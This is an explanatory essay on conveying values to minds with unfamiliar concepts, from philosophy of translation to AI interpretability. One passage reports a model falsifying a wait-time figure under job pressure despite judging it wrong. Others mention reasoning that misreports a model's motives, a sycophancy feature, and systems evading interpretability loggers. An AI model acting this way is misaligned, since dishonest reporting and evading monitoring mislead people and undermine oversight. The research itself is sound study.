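# Conveying Human Values to Minds with Radically Different Concepts

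## What it takes to convey a value to a mind with different concepts

Conveying a value means getting another mind to understand something people use to judge conduct, such as fairness, cruelty or consent. Within one community this is mostly easy, because both sides already have the ideas needed to explain it. A parent who tells a child to divide a cake fairly can assume the child knows what a cake is, what a share is, and what it is like to get the small one. The task becomes hard when the other mind lacks some of those ideas, or when nobody knows whether it has them. Anthropologists, missionaries and philosophers of language encountered this difficulty with other peoples. It has since become a practical question for AI systems and remains a speculative one for aliens. In each case, a person or group (the *teacher*) tries to convey a value to another mind (the *learner*).

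### Concepts and ontologies

A *concept* is a reusable part of a thought. In an example from Shea's article *Concepts* (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, 2024), someone who thinks that birds fly is using a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use either again in other thoughts. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes the main candidates: a representation in the mind, an ability (such as telling cats from other things and drawing the right inferences about them), or an abstract object of the kind that serves as the meaning of a word. Most cognitive scientists assume the first. The second is usually enough for a teacher, because abilities are what tests can measure.

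Shea also distinguishes a concept from the information a thinker stores with it, which includes facts, typical examples, sensory images and emotional associations. Two people can have a concept of the same thing and store very different information with it. Someone who believes arthritis occurs in the muscles is wrong about arthritis but still has a concept of it. A learner may therefore have the concept of fairness despite holding odd beliefs about it, or lack the concept despite getting several facts about fairness right.

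A mind's *ontology* is the set of things, properties and relations it uses to model the world. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, give an example from developmental psychology. Young children watch an adult pour equal amounts of liquid into a short wide glass and a tall thin one, then insist that the tall glass holds more. They saw everything the adult saw but lack the concept of volume, so a child and an adult may find it hard to agree on how to divide juice fairly. A shared word can hide such a difference. Followers of Aristotle and Newton both speak of "motion", but the Aristotelian wants to explain how things change in quality and the Newtonian how projectiles travel.

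### Value concepts, thin and thick

A *value concept* is one that people use to judge things better or worse, right or wrong. Some value concepts only judge, and philosophers call these *thin*. Calling an act bad, for example, condemns it but tells the hearer almost nothing else about it. *Thick* concepts describe as well as judge. Calling an act selfish condemns it and also reports that the agent put himself well ahead of other people, which is not true of many bad acts. Similarly, calling a remark rude condemns it and implies that it gave offence. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen 2016), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives kind, courageous, tactful and cruel as further examples.

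Bernard Williams, the philosopher who named thick concepts, described them as both guiding action and guided by the world. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, illustrates both halves with infidelity. An accusation of infidelity gives people a reason to act, and it is unfounded if the accused never went back on any agreement. Philosophers dispute whether the judging and the describing can be separated. It matters more to a teacher that many thick concepts are local. "Chaste" has a role within a particular sexual morality and "noble" within a culture of honour, and a learner from elsewhere may have had no use for either.

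A mind cannot hold a value without the concepts that value depends on. When someone makes a promise, she tells another person that she will do something later, and by saying so gives that person a claim on her. A learner with no notion of speakers, later acts or claims cannot value keeping promises. An engineer might still build it to behave as promise-keepers do in familiar settings, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm without any concept of comfort. But the learner would have no basis for deciding what to do in an unfamiliar case, such as a promise extracted by threats.

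Thin concepts don't solve this problem. A learner told to do good and avoid wrong still has to find out which things are good and which are wrong, and the explanation will rely on concepts such as promises, injuries and lies. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, illustrate the point with the rule in Isaac Asimov's robot stories against hurting people or standing by while they come to harm. Nobody can give that rule to a system that has no concept of harm. We therefore have to establish whether an AI system shares human concepts before we can ask whether it shares human goals. Rane and colleagues, who come from cognitive science, put these questions in the same order.

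A learner told to respect whatever people call a promise would need a human to identify the promises in every new case. Cappelen and Dever consider the same move in the opposite direction, where people coin the word "gloobish" for whatever feature makes an AI system's red light flash. The word is easy to coin but helps very little, since people still cannot recognise a gloobish thing without watching the light.

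### Repeating, understanding and adopting

After a lesson that seems to have gone well, the learner may only be able to repeat the teacher's words. It may *understand* the value, meaning it can apply the concept as those who hold the value do. Or it may have *adopted* the value, meaning the value motivates it.

A visitor to a community that prizes chastity might be able to recite her hosts' definition of it in her first week, yet misjudge half the cases they put to her because she thinks chastity is a matter of marriage law. Two years later, she might be able to predict what they will praise and what will shock them, but still have no wish to live as they do and think no worse of people who don't. Moore, following Williams, considers it ordinary for someone, such as an anthropologist or a historian, to understand an evaluative outlook without sharing it.

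Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) measured the first gap in language models, the AI systems that produce text. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, they asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right, but they failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an instance of a concept they had correctly defined. For example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote lines that did not rhyme.

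Mancoridis and colleagues offer an explanation that applies well beyond those models. A few questions are enough to test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and someone who can define a haiku correctly can nearly always recognize one. A mind that misunderstands things in other ways can pass the same test while understanding much less.

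Newer models still apply concepts unevenly. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) uses puzzles built around simple concepts such as above and below. The open model Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of ten test items for 93% of the tasks, but all ten for only 23%. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model recognised mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying that knowledge. This gap depends heavily on the test. It was small on a second benchmark, and on a third, one model did better at applying than at recognising.

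Models do better on value concepts themselves. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had models pick which of four possible actions best fitted a named value, such as benevolence or security. Four models averaged 88.7% accuracy, close to the 91.3% that human experts reached on a sample. Two of the four, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, had written the actions, which may have made the task easier, but choosing the right action still takes a good deal more than repeating a definition.

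The clearest example of the gap between understanding a value and adopting it comes from *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026). Dana, who works in a hospital office, has to record the quarter's average emergency wait. It was thirty-eight minutes, but the state pays a bonus for anything below thirty, and the director has said that the bonus covers three jobs, including Dana's. When asked what Dana should do, the small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently chose to record the true figure. When told that it was Dana, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across all the scenarios counted, it took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five.

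Haste may explain some of this gap, since the model reasoned before judging but had to act with a single letter. It cannot explain all of it, because the gap shrank when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure and kept the format. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the gap, but Tulu 3, which another developer built from the same underlying network, did not. The difference came from post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. A model's understanding of honesty therefore does not by itself determine whether it acts honestly.

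A lapse under pressure is weak evidence that the learner never adopted the value. Most people who break promises still value keeping them, and Huang and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the values people professed on a questionnaire and the values they acted on in the scenarios (0.4, compared with 0.3 for the models). A learner can adopt a value to a greater or lesser degree, but it must also understand the value. If it misunderstands the value, then however intensely it cares, it has adopted a different value with the same name.

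### Who the learner might be

How much a teacher can rely on depends on what the two sides have in common before the lesson starts.

| Learner | Body | Needs | Environment | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People of another culture | Shared | Largely shared | Same planet, different customs | Different, but either side can learn |
| AI systems trained largely on human text | None like ours | None plainly like ours | Mostly through human records | Shared words |
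| AI systems trained on other data | None like ours | None plainly like ours | Whatever their data cover | Often none |
| Imagined aliens | Unknown | Perhaps survival | The same physical laws | None |

People of another culture are the easiest case, though even their concepts can differ from ours. Shea notes that the distinction between cutting and breaking, which looks obvious to an English speaker, is not universal, whereas people across cultures do seem to organise their concepts of walking, running and the like along common lines. People can understand each other largely because they share experiences. Rane and colleagues point out that two people can talk about apples because both have seen, held and eaten some, even if one pictures a red apple and the other a green one. Common experience does less to settle what love or democracy means, but it gives people a starting point for discussing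 them.

AI systems trained on text learn words without experiencing the things they refer to. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as relying on human writing, which already records what people have learned through their bodies and social lives. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested how closely models match people's understanding of abstract concepts. They gave 21 models a list of 293 abstract nouns and asked for the properties and situations that came to mind. The models relied more on word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and inner states less often. The best model's answers had a correlation of 0.37 with human answers, while a correlation of about 0.97 would be expected between two groups of people. But when the researchers asked models to rate words directly on dimensions such as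 emotion and morality, the best reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of 0.89.

An earlier study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found a different weakness. Models that learned from language alone did tolerably on emotion but poorly on sensation and movement. Both results could be right if a model can report that a word carries emotion when asked, but doesn't take that emotion into account unprompted. A teacher would then get the right answer about grief or humiliation by asking, but couldn't count on the learner to raise the subject.

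Cappelen and Dever warn that when a system prints "Lucie is high risk", the output may not mean what the same sentence would mean from a person, even though it is in fluent English.

Some researchers expect these differences to disappear as models grow. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think the differences are more likely to increase, because systems that outperform people will form concepts that people lack. The evidence from Chlapanis and colleagues is mixed. Larger models rated words more as people do, but their free associations were no closer to human ones, and the models resembled one another far more than they resembled anyone who took the original tests.

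AI systems whose concepts come from other data may not even share our words. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and acquired concepts that no chess book contained. Hewitt and colleagues recount how researchers extracted some of these concepts and taught them to four leading grandmasters, so people can learn some concepts that are strange to them. It helped that AlphaZero and the grandmasters used the same board. Cappelen and Dever imagine a harder case, in which a system searches medical, weather and traffic records to find out why people in a town are dying younger, and finds a cause that fits none of our categories of disease or violence. Even that system shares something with its makers, who built it to sort the world for human purposes.

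Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Cappelen and Dever are more hopeful about lions, which resemble us in many of the ways that matter. Invented aliens share with us only what their creators allow, and Cappelen and Dever are much less hopeful about the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which has no evident goals or picture of the world. The ocean is a useful limiting case because it lacks what a teacher would otherwise rely on without noticing.

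### Two directions of interpretation

With any of these learners, the teacher has to find out which concepts the learner has, and the learner has to find out what the teacher's value words mean. In the quarrel over the juice, the adult has to discover that by "more" the child means a higher level in the glass, and the child has to work out that "fair" concerns an amount it cannot yet conceive of. Errors by one lead to errors by the other. If the adult mistakes the child's confusion for greed and lectures the child about greed, the child will learn that fairness has something to do with wanting the tall glass.

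Hewitt and colleagues describe the same situation between people and machines, where each side has concepts the other lacks, and they expect many concepts that seem shared to turn out to differ. Rane and colleagues add that people rarely settle such differences in advance and instead adjust to one another as they talk. This is one reason to treat the two directions as a single exchange.

Conveying a value to a mind with different concepts follows a rough order. The teacher first works out what the learner's words or signals mean, and which of them express values. The teacher then tests whether the learner has a concept that picks out the same thing as the teacher's. If it doesn't, the teacher must find another way to put the value in the learner's terms, and may explain it by metaphor, teach it by example, or both. The teacher then checks what the learner has understood, and often has to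 go back a step or two. The last task is to keep the value intact as the learner's concepts change, which continues for as long as the learner keeps learning. For example, a child who comes to understand volume has to work out again what a fair share of the juice is.

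## Working out what an unknown mind means

A teacher who wants to know what a learner's words mean can usually use a dictionary, a bilingual speaker or a related language. Since 1960 philosophers have asked how much she could understand without any of these, and whether the evidence would lead her to a single answer. They call the task *radical translation* when she only has to match sentences of one language with sentences of another. In *radical interpretation* she also has to work out what the learner believes and wants.

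### The field linguist

The best-known case comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. A linguist visits a people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "There's a rabbit" as a first guess.

The linguist can't learn much more just by listening. Suppose the language has three one-word sentences, which mean "animal", "white" and "rabbit". If the speaker says only one of them when a white rabbit appears, she doesn't learn that he would also have accepted the other two. So she has to ask "Gavagai?" in different situations and note whether he agrees, disagrees or does neither.

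For that she must know what agreement sounds like, and she can't rely on gestures, because Turkish ones are nearly the reverse of English ones. Suppose the man answers her questions with either "evet" or "yok". She can repeat back to him things he has just said unprompted. If he mostly replies "evet", it probably means yes, because people tend to agree with what they have just said. She can also answer his remarks with each word and see which one leaves him calmer.

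She must also find out what prompts each answer. If the man knows that someone is away tracking a giraffe, he will agree all day that someone is, whatever he sees. So she asks "Gavagai?" with no rabbit about, gets "yok", shows him a rabbit and asks again. If the answer changes to "evet", the sight of the rabbit changed it. Quine defined a sentence's *stimulus meaning* as the set of stimulations that would prompt a speaker to agree to it, paired with the set that would prompt him to disagree. "Gavagai" and "There's a rabbit" match if the first has the same stimulus meaning for the man as the second has for the linguist. Some logical words can be identified the same way. A word means "not" if adding it to any short sentence turns agreement into disagreement and vice versa.

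At this point the linguist has matched whole sentences but still doesn't know what the word "gavagai" refers to. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing can't distinguish these, because pointing at the rabbit also means pointing at the part and the stage. She might point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, her question assumes that she has translated "is the same as" correctly. If the local phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", the man will say "evet" even though gavagais are rabbit parts. Every further question relies on some other translation that she could adjust in the same way.

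### What the indeterminacy thesis claims

Quine's *indeterminacy thesis* is that linguists could write different manuals for translating a language, each of which fits everything its speakers would say in any circumstances. The manuals would still conflict over countless sentences, and no fact would make one of them right. He accepted that people translate successfully every day, and that a linguist has good practical reasons to translate a word as "rabbit" if this keeps the conversation running smoothly. Quine denied only that she would discover this way what the word really refers to.

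The rabbit example supports a limited form of the thesis, in which the manuals disagree about what words refer to but agree on which sentences are true. Quine also argued for a stronger form, in which they disagree about the truth of whole sentences. When an observation contradicts a scientific theory, a scientist can revise different parts of it or blame the instruments, and each repair produces a different theory that fits the same data. A linguist translating everything a people believe about the world can therefore credit them with either of two theories that agree on every observation. Quine held that the physical facts determine any facts about meaning. Since even all the physical facts leave the choice between the theories open, he concluded that no fact makes one choice right and the other wrong.

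The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that every science faces this problem. More than one theory of trees will always fit the evidence, and nobody concludes that there are no trees. Quine replied that the problem is worse for translation, because more than one translation would be possible even after we settle on a complete theory of nature. His reply assumes that facts about behaviour are the only physical facts relevant to meaning, so a critic who thinks that the workings of the brain also matter can reject it. Other critics, including John Searle, objected that the thesis would also apply to our own words, so that none of us could know what we ourselves mean.

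The pure form of the thesis need not worry a teacher of values, because two translation manuals that fit everything a learner would ever say will always give the same predictions about what it will say next. A shortage of evidence is a bigger problem. The teacher will have observed the learner in a limited number of situations, and manuals that give the same predictions for all of those may give different ones for the next. Quine thought that translations have less room to diverge the more directly a sentence depends on what the speaker can see and hear. By that measure, translations of "That was a fair division" have more room to diverge than translations of "There's a rabbit."

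### Holding belief steady

Donald Davidson, Quine's most famous student, wanted the interpreter to end up with a theory of the speaker's language. For every sentence, the theory should give the conditions under which it is true, as in this case:

"Es regnet" is true in German if and only if it is raining.

The interpreter begins by noticing that a speaker accepts "Es regnet" as true when it is raining nearby. The speaker does so because of what the sentence means and what they believe about the weather. The interpreter knows neither, and needs one to work out the other. Davidson's solution is to assume that the speaker is right about the rain, and so take the sentence to mean that it is raining. This applies the *principle of charity*, the rule that an interpreter should read a speaker as mostly right and reasonable by the interpreter's own standards.

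She then tests her guess on other occasions and in other sentences, which lets her break sentences down into words and exclude some silly theories. On one such theory, "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. That sentence alone can't rule the theory out, because the sentence is true and grass is green. But speakers also use "Schnee" in other sentences when there is snow about, and the theory fails on those. Finally, she goes back over her work and allows for mistakes she can explain, such as a speaker mistaking the sound of hail on the roof for rain.

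Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that charity in interpretation "is forced on us". An interpreter who assumed nothing about a speaker's beliefs could not begin to interpret what the speaker says. Nor could she catch the speaker in a mistake, because she can recognise a mistake about rain, for example, only if she already agrees with the speaker about a great deal else.

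Charity still leaves the interpreter some choices. Suppose someone regularly calls emeralds blue. The interpreter can take her to mean *green* by "blue" and to be right about emeralds, or to mean *blue* and be wrong about them. Davidson thought either reading would work if the interpreter used it consistently. He compared the choice to the one between Fahrenheit and centigrade, which gives nobody a reason to doubt that temperature is real. He disagreed with Quine on this point.

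### Lewis's Karl and Grandy's humanity

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis allows the interpreter far more evidence. She knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, the state of each particle in his body and what he would do in other circumstances. From these facts she has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis uses this case to ask what would make one interpretation of Karl correct. He doesn't offer it as a practical method, and nobody could carry it out.

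Lewis gives six constraints. Karl's beliefs and desires should be roughly those he ought to have (charity). They should also give him good reasons for what he does, so that he takes an available action with the highest expected value given those beliefs and desires (rationalisation). He and the people he talks to should generally try to speak the truth in their language, and expect the same of each other (truthfulness). A finite and fairly simple set of rules should generate the meanings of all his sentences (generativity). What he is disposed to say should normally reveal what he believes (manifestation). His beliefs and desires should be the same whether the interpreter states them in his language or in hers (the triangle principle).

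Lewis's charity makes room for honest error. If all of Karl's evidence has pointed the wrong way, it would be perverse to credit him with our beliefs. The interpreter should instead look for a single method of learning from evidence, call it *I*, for which both of these hold approximately:

*I*(our evidence) = our beliefs

*I*(Karl's evidence) = Karl's beliefs

Karl may then be as wrong as we would have been in his place. Lewis treats desires in the same way, but assumes shared basic values instead of a shared method. His approach is close to the *principle of humanity*, which the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a year earlier in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). Under Grandy's principle, the interpreter assumes that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world much as her own are, and attributes to him the attitudes she thinks she would have in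 his circumstances.

An extended version of Davidson's example shows how these rules can conflict. In the original, a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each. Suppose also that a notice on the quay promised a yawl at noon, and that the two of you are competing to be first to photograph a ketch. You lower your camera, and he raises his.

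An interpreter who applies Davidson's charity to the remark alone will reason that your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, so his belief is true and he uses "yawl" to mean *ketch*. One who follows Grandy will ask what she herself would have thought after reading the notice and glancing at the boat, and will conclude that he means *yawl* and has made an understandable mistake. Lewis prefers to work out a person's beliefs and desires from everything he does, treating speech as just more behaviour, and only then to assign meanings to his words. On this approach, the raised camera suggests that your companion knows the boat is a ketch, means *yawl* by "yawl", and wants you to miss your picture.

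Interpreters can revise a first reading. Davidson's interpreter allows for explicable error, and Grandy's would eventually notice the camera. The starting point still matters, because an interpreter with limited evidence will explain away whatever conflicts with what she settled first. Lewis complained that Davidson's approach relies too heavily on language to reveal belief. His complaint applies especially to a learner that produces language easily but whose other conduct is harder to observe.

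Lewis granted that the reference of single words might remain undetermined, and that an imperfect fit allows several compromises. But he refused to believe that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, the proof would show that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints. He introduced this view with the word "Credo" ("I believe"), presenting it as a belief he had no argument for.

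Lewis (1983) changed his mind about the evidence in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, where he admits to having stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way" and also considers others of Karl's kind. His original question would be the right one only for a unique being, such as the ocean in *Solaris*. With most human learners, an interpreter can also use the behavior of many others like them.

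### Could a whole set of concepts defy translation?

All of these methods assume that an interpretation exists to be found. One might suppose that a sufficiently strange mind would have concepts that no translation could reach. Davidson argues that this supposition makes no sense. His argument runs as follows:

1. Two speakers have different *conceptual schemes* (systems of concepts for making sense of the world) only if their languages cannot be translated into each other.
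2. A wholly alien scheme would therefore be a language of which we could translate no significant part.
3. To call it a language at all, we would need a test other than translation. The usual candidates are that a language organises the world, or our experience of it, or else that it fits them.
4. Organising won't serve as the test. People organise a closet by arranging the things in it. A language that organised cabbages and railways, or experiences such as stubbing a toe, would have to pick out the same things as ours, and we could translate it.
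5. Fitting comes down to truth, because a theory that fits all the possible evidence is simply a true theory. An alien scheme would be one that is largely true but untranslatable.
6. We don't understand truth independently of translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for each sentence *s*, a statement of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*", where *p* is *s* itself or its translation into our language.
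7. So we can make no sense of a language that is largely true and wholly untranslatable.

Someone might try to reach an untranslatable language through an intermediate one. For example, English speakers might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians to translate Plutonian, though nobody could translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating anything. If he said he was, we would have only our own translation of his words to go on, and we would begin to doubt that translation.

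Davidson argues that when translation partly fails, an interpreter can identify the gap only against a background of successful translation, and no evidence will force her to call it a difference in concepts rather than in beliefs. He adds that we shouldn't announce that all speakers share one scheme either, because we can't make sense of that claim if we can't make sense of there being several schemes.

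The sixth premise is the most doubtful. Tarski's requirement covers how to state a theory of truth for a language we can translate. It does not rule out true sentences that we cannot translate. People with no physics could not put "space-time is curved" into their language, yet it is true. Davidson could answer that they might learn physics, and that they could tell the physicists were speaking a language because they could translate the rest of what the physicists said. That is a good answer, but it concerns the languages people could recognise and does not settle whether others might exist. Read this way, the argument establishes that we would never have good reason to credit a mind with language if we could translate none of it. It still allows for very large gaps in translation, which a teacher of values has to be ready for.

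### When the learner is an AI system

Cappelen and Dever doubt that the Quine–Davidson procedure always yields a translation, even in favourable conditions. An interpreter might see that a system is sorting objects intelligently, yet find that none of her own categories divides them the same way. They imagine such a system, which traces early deaths to an unfamiliar cause. Davidson, who always allowed for local gaps in translation, has a good reply. We can identify the hospital patients, migrating birds and weather systems in which the AI finds its pattern, and these shared objects enable us to say that we lack its category.

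A harder case for Davidson is a map-making AI whose designers let it improve its own methods. Its maps come to use a strange geometry, merge spatial relations with temporal and political ones, and contain symbols that make sense only in relation to all the others. Eventually nobody can read them. Davidson would ask why we should still call them maps. An interpreter can start from the way a vehicle steers by them, if one does so successfully, but if nobody can find any use of that sort, she has no reason to look for meaning in them.

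Cappelen and Dever partly agree. They imagine an owner who claims that a pet rock is reporting snow because of where its quartz crystals lie, and they object that not just any property can give a thing meaning. Anyone who credits an alien system with content has to explain how features of that kind could produce it. This requirement preserves Davidson's conclusion about total failure, but an interpreter could know which territory a map covers, and that it guides vehicles well, without any idea what a particular mark means. For such cases, Cappelen and Dever suggest either finding a workable substitute among our own concepts or acquiring the alien one.

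They give more weight to the worry that an AI system may have no beliefs or desires, no knowledge, and no rational actions. Radical interpretation needs a subject with at least one of these, depending on the version, and without them the principle of charity could not be applied. They mostly discuss classifiers and the early language model GPT-3. An agent that pursues a task through many steps gives an interpreter much more behaviour to make sense of, although a sceptic can still deny that it believes anything.

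David Chalmers gives the best reply in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The system need not have beliefs and desires in the full human sense, if it has states that play similar roles, which Chalmers calls *generalized propositional attitudes*. Even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. Such states help predict what a system will do, and an interpreter can attribute them without deciding whether the system has a mind.

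Interpreting a system by what it seems to be trying to do can be too easy, because several descriptions may fit the same behaviour. We could equally well describe an old-fashioned thermostat as trying to keep a room at a certain temperature or a metal strip at a certain curvature, and it does too little for us to tell which description is better. Fewer descriptions fit a more complex system, because they have to account for more behaviour. Cappelen and Dever propose that, since AI systems are human tools, an interpreter can also read a system's output in light of what its makers and users want from it. That works well for a tumour classifier. It would be misleading for a system that had acquired goals its makers never intended, and those are the goals someone teaching it human values would most want to discover.

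### Reading attitudes from the inside

Karl's interpreter needed facts that nobody could collect about a person. Chalmers points out that we can know nearly all the corresponding facts about an AI system. These facts include its network structure, its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) and how it would respond to other inputs. He proposes using them for *propositional interpretability*, which means working out a system's attitudes to propositions, such as the belief that it is hot outside. His long-term goal is *thought logging*, in which a second system lists the first one's attitudes over time. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

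We would learn much less from a list of active concepts. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if we knew the complete proposition, we would still need to know the system's attitude toward it. Believing that lenders often refuse loans to a certain group is different from having that as a goal.

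Quine and Davidson restricted the interpreter to what a speaker says and does. An interpreter who can look inside the mind can also find out what a given internal state responds to, and can alter that state to see what changes. In an experiment that Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues taught a network to play the board game Othello, then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's activations. A probe could detect from the activations alone whether a particular square held a black tile. When researchers changed the pattern for a black tile into the pattern for a white one, the network made moves better suited to a white tile. This is much stronger evidence that the network keeps track of the board than good play would be.

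Quine would not have accepted that we can tell what an internal state means from what activates it and what amplifying it does. A state that responds to rabbits also responds to undetached rabbit parts, and amplifying it has the same effects under either description. Chalmers accepts that evidence about how a system uses a state often leaves several interpretations open, while correlations with the outside world work less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Some researchers hope to exclude the odder interpretations mathematically, using the idea of a natural latent.

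Chalmers surveyed the available methods in January 2025. Each of them could supply part of a thought log.

*Causal tracing* locates the activity a model depends on when it produces a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Researchers adjusted the relevant layer so that a model placed the tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But when they gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not supply "the Eiffel Tower", so they had evidently changed something narrower than a belief. The method also handles only one fact at a time.

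To train a probe, a researcher must already know the truth about whatever the system is representing, which is easy for a game board but hard for most of the world. Researchers also usually have to train a separate probe for each proposition. Jiahai Feng and colleagues reduced the need for this in 2024 with probes that find a name and a country in a model's activity and then detect whether the model has linked them, as in "Greg lives in Italy". This worked in miniature worlds with a fixed set of names and relations.

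*Sparse auto-encoders* can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. A sparse auto-encoder is a second network that redescribes a model's activity using a huge number of features, only a few of which are active at once. The largest one applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, had 34 million features, with around 100 active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, though Claude itself interpreted them. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes to other bridges. When researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The features mostly correspond to concepts, so they don't show what the model believes or wants regarding the bridge.

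A model that reasons in words before answering produces something that already looks like a thought log. Chalmers calls this record "pre-interpreted" because it is written in ordinary sentences and may include references to goals and probabilities. But the reasoning is often an inaccurate account of why the model gave its answer, and it is likely to leave out important attitudes.

Better tools can help researchers read more from a network, but some difficulties are inherent in interpretation. According to the most popular theories of mental content, what a state represents depends partly on the system's surroundings, so a complete record of the system's internal states would not be enough to interpret them. Some of the system's propositions may have no equivalent in any human language, in which case a log of them would need new notation and would still capture them imperfectly. A sophisticated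 system might also find ways to evade the logger. Chalmers expected the project to take decades.

For conveying values, the most serious limit in Chalmers's survey is that the methods were much better at finding concepts and belief-like states than at finding goals. A feature's label can also mislead. Researchers found a feature in Claude that was active when the model was being sycophantic. But someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, and Chalmers notes that the feature may reflect only a habit or trait of the model. If so, we could use it to detect that Claude was flattering someone, but not to learn whether Claude had a concept of flattery or considered it a fault.

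## Recognising which words express values

An interpreter who can translate much of what a learner says may still not know which of its words express values. Suppose she lives among people who call it "dorva" to return a stray goat, to sit up with the sick, and to let the oldest person drink first. The word could mean *good*, but it could also mean *customary* if people there have always done these things, *pleasant* if they enjoy them, or *commanded* if a chief or a god ordered them.

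She can look for cases that fit some of these meanings but not others. If her hosts call a night's nursing "dorva" even though it left the nurse exhausted and miserable, the word doesn't mean *pleasant*. If they use it for a kindness nobody ordered, or refuse to use it for something the chief did order, it doesn't mean *commanded*. It is harder to rule out *customary*, because most of what people admire is also what they are used to. She may have to wait until someone does something new, such as sheltering a family from an enemy village, and see what her hosts call it.

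She can also ask, "Everyone does it, but is it dorva?" Her question borrows from an argument by the philosopher G. E. Moore, which *'Good' On Twin Earth* (Sayre-McCord, 1997) retells. Moore noticed that whatever definition of "good" someone proposes, a person who understands the words can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit it are good. If her hosts argue about the answer, "dorva" doesn't simply mean *customary*. The test can rule out a translation this way, but it doesn't show that the word expresses a value, because "Everyone does it, but is it lucky?" is also a sensible question.

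Recognising which words express values requires watching what people do with them. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* repeats the signs described by the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. People tend to act on their judgements about what is "good" and "right", and normally give those judgements particular weight in deciding what to do. They also use these words to recommend, praise and blame, whereas they don't blame someone by calling him "unlucky".

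### Hare's missionary

The English philosopher R. M. Hare argued that "good" is the right translation of a word because people use that word as a general term of praise. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, quote his example from *The Language of Morals* (1952), though they reject its stereotype of native peoples. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals whose general term of praise happens to be the word "good". They apply it to people who are "bold and burly" and collect more scalps than average, while the missionary applies it to the meek and gentle. The islanders find his choices peculiar, but they know that he is commending the people he calls good.

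Hare's argument runs as follows:

1. If an islander says that it is good to collect scalps and the missionary says that it isn't, they really disagree.
2. Two people really disagree only if they mean the same thing by the words in dispute. Otherwise, as Merli (2020), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, puts it, they are talking past each other.
3. So the missionary and the islander mean the same thing by "good".
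4. They apply the word to very different people and acts.
5. So what people apply "good" to does not determine its meaning.

Hare concluded that the meaning of "good" lies in its use to commend. This makes him a *non-cognitivist*, someone who thinks that value words mainly express attitudes or give guidance rather than state facts. On his view, an interpreter should find the word people use for praise in general, translate it as "good", and treat what they apply it to as their moral opinion. This rule keeps her own morality out of the translation, since she can't refuse to translate a word as "good" merely because she disapproves of the people its users admire.

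### Whether "good" refers as "water" does

Other philosophers hoped to explain "good" the way Hilary Putnam had explained "water". Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and rain isn't H2O but another compound. The inhabitants call it "water" and describe it just as we describe ours, yet their word refers to a different liquid. On this account, "water" refers to whatever kind of stuff prompts people to use the word, and they can use it successfully for centuries before any chemist discovers what that stuff is. "Good" might likewise refer to whatever natural property prompts us to use it. If that property turned out to be pleasure, goodness would be pleasure, even though "good" and "pleasure" differ in meaning.

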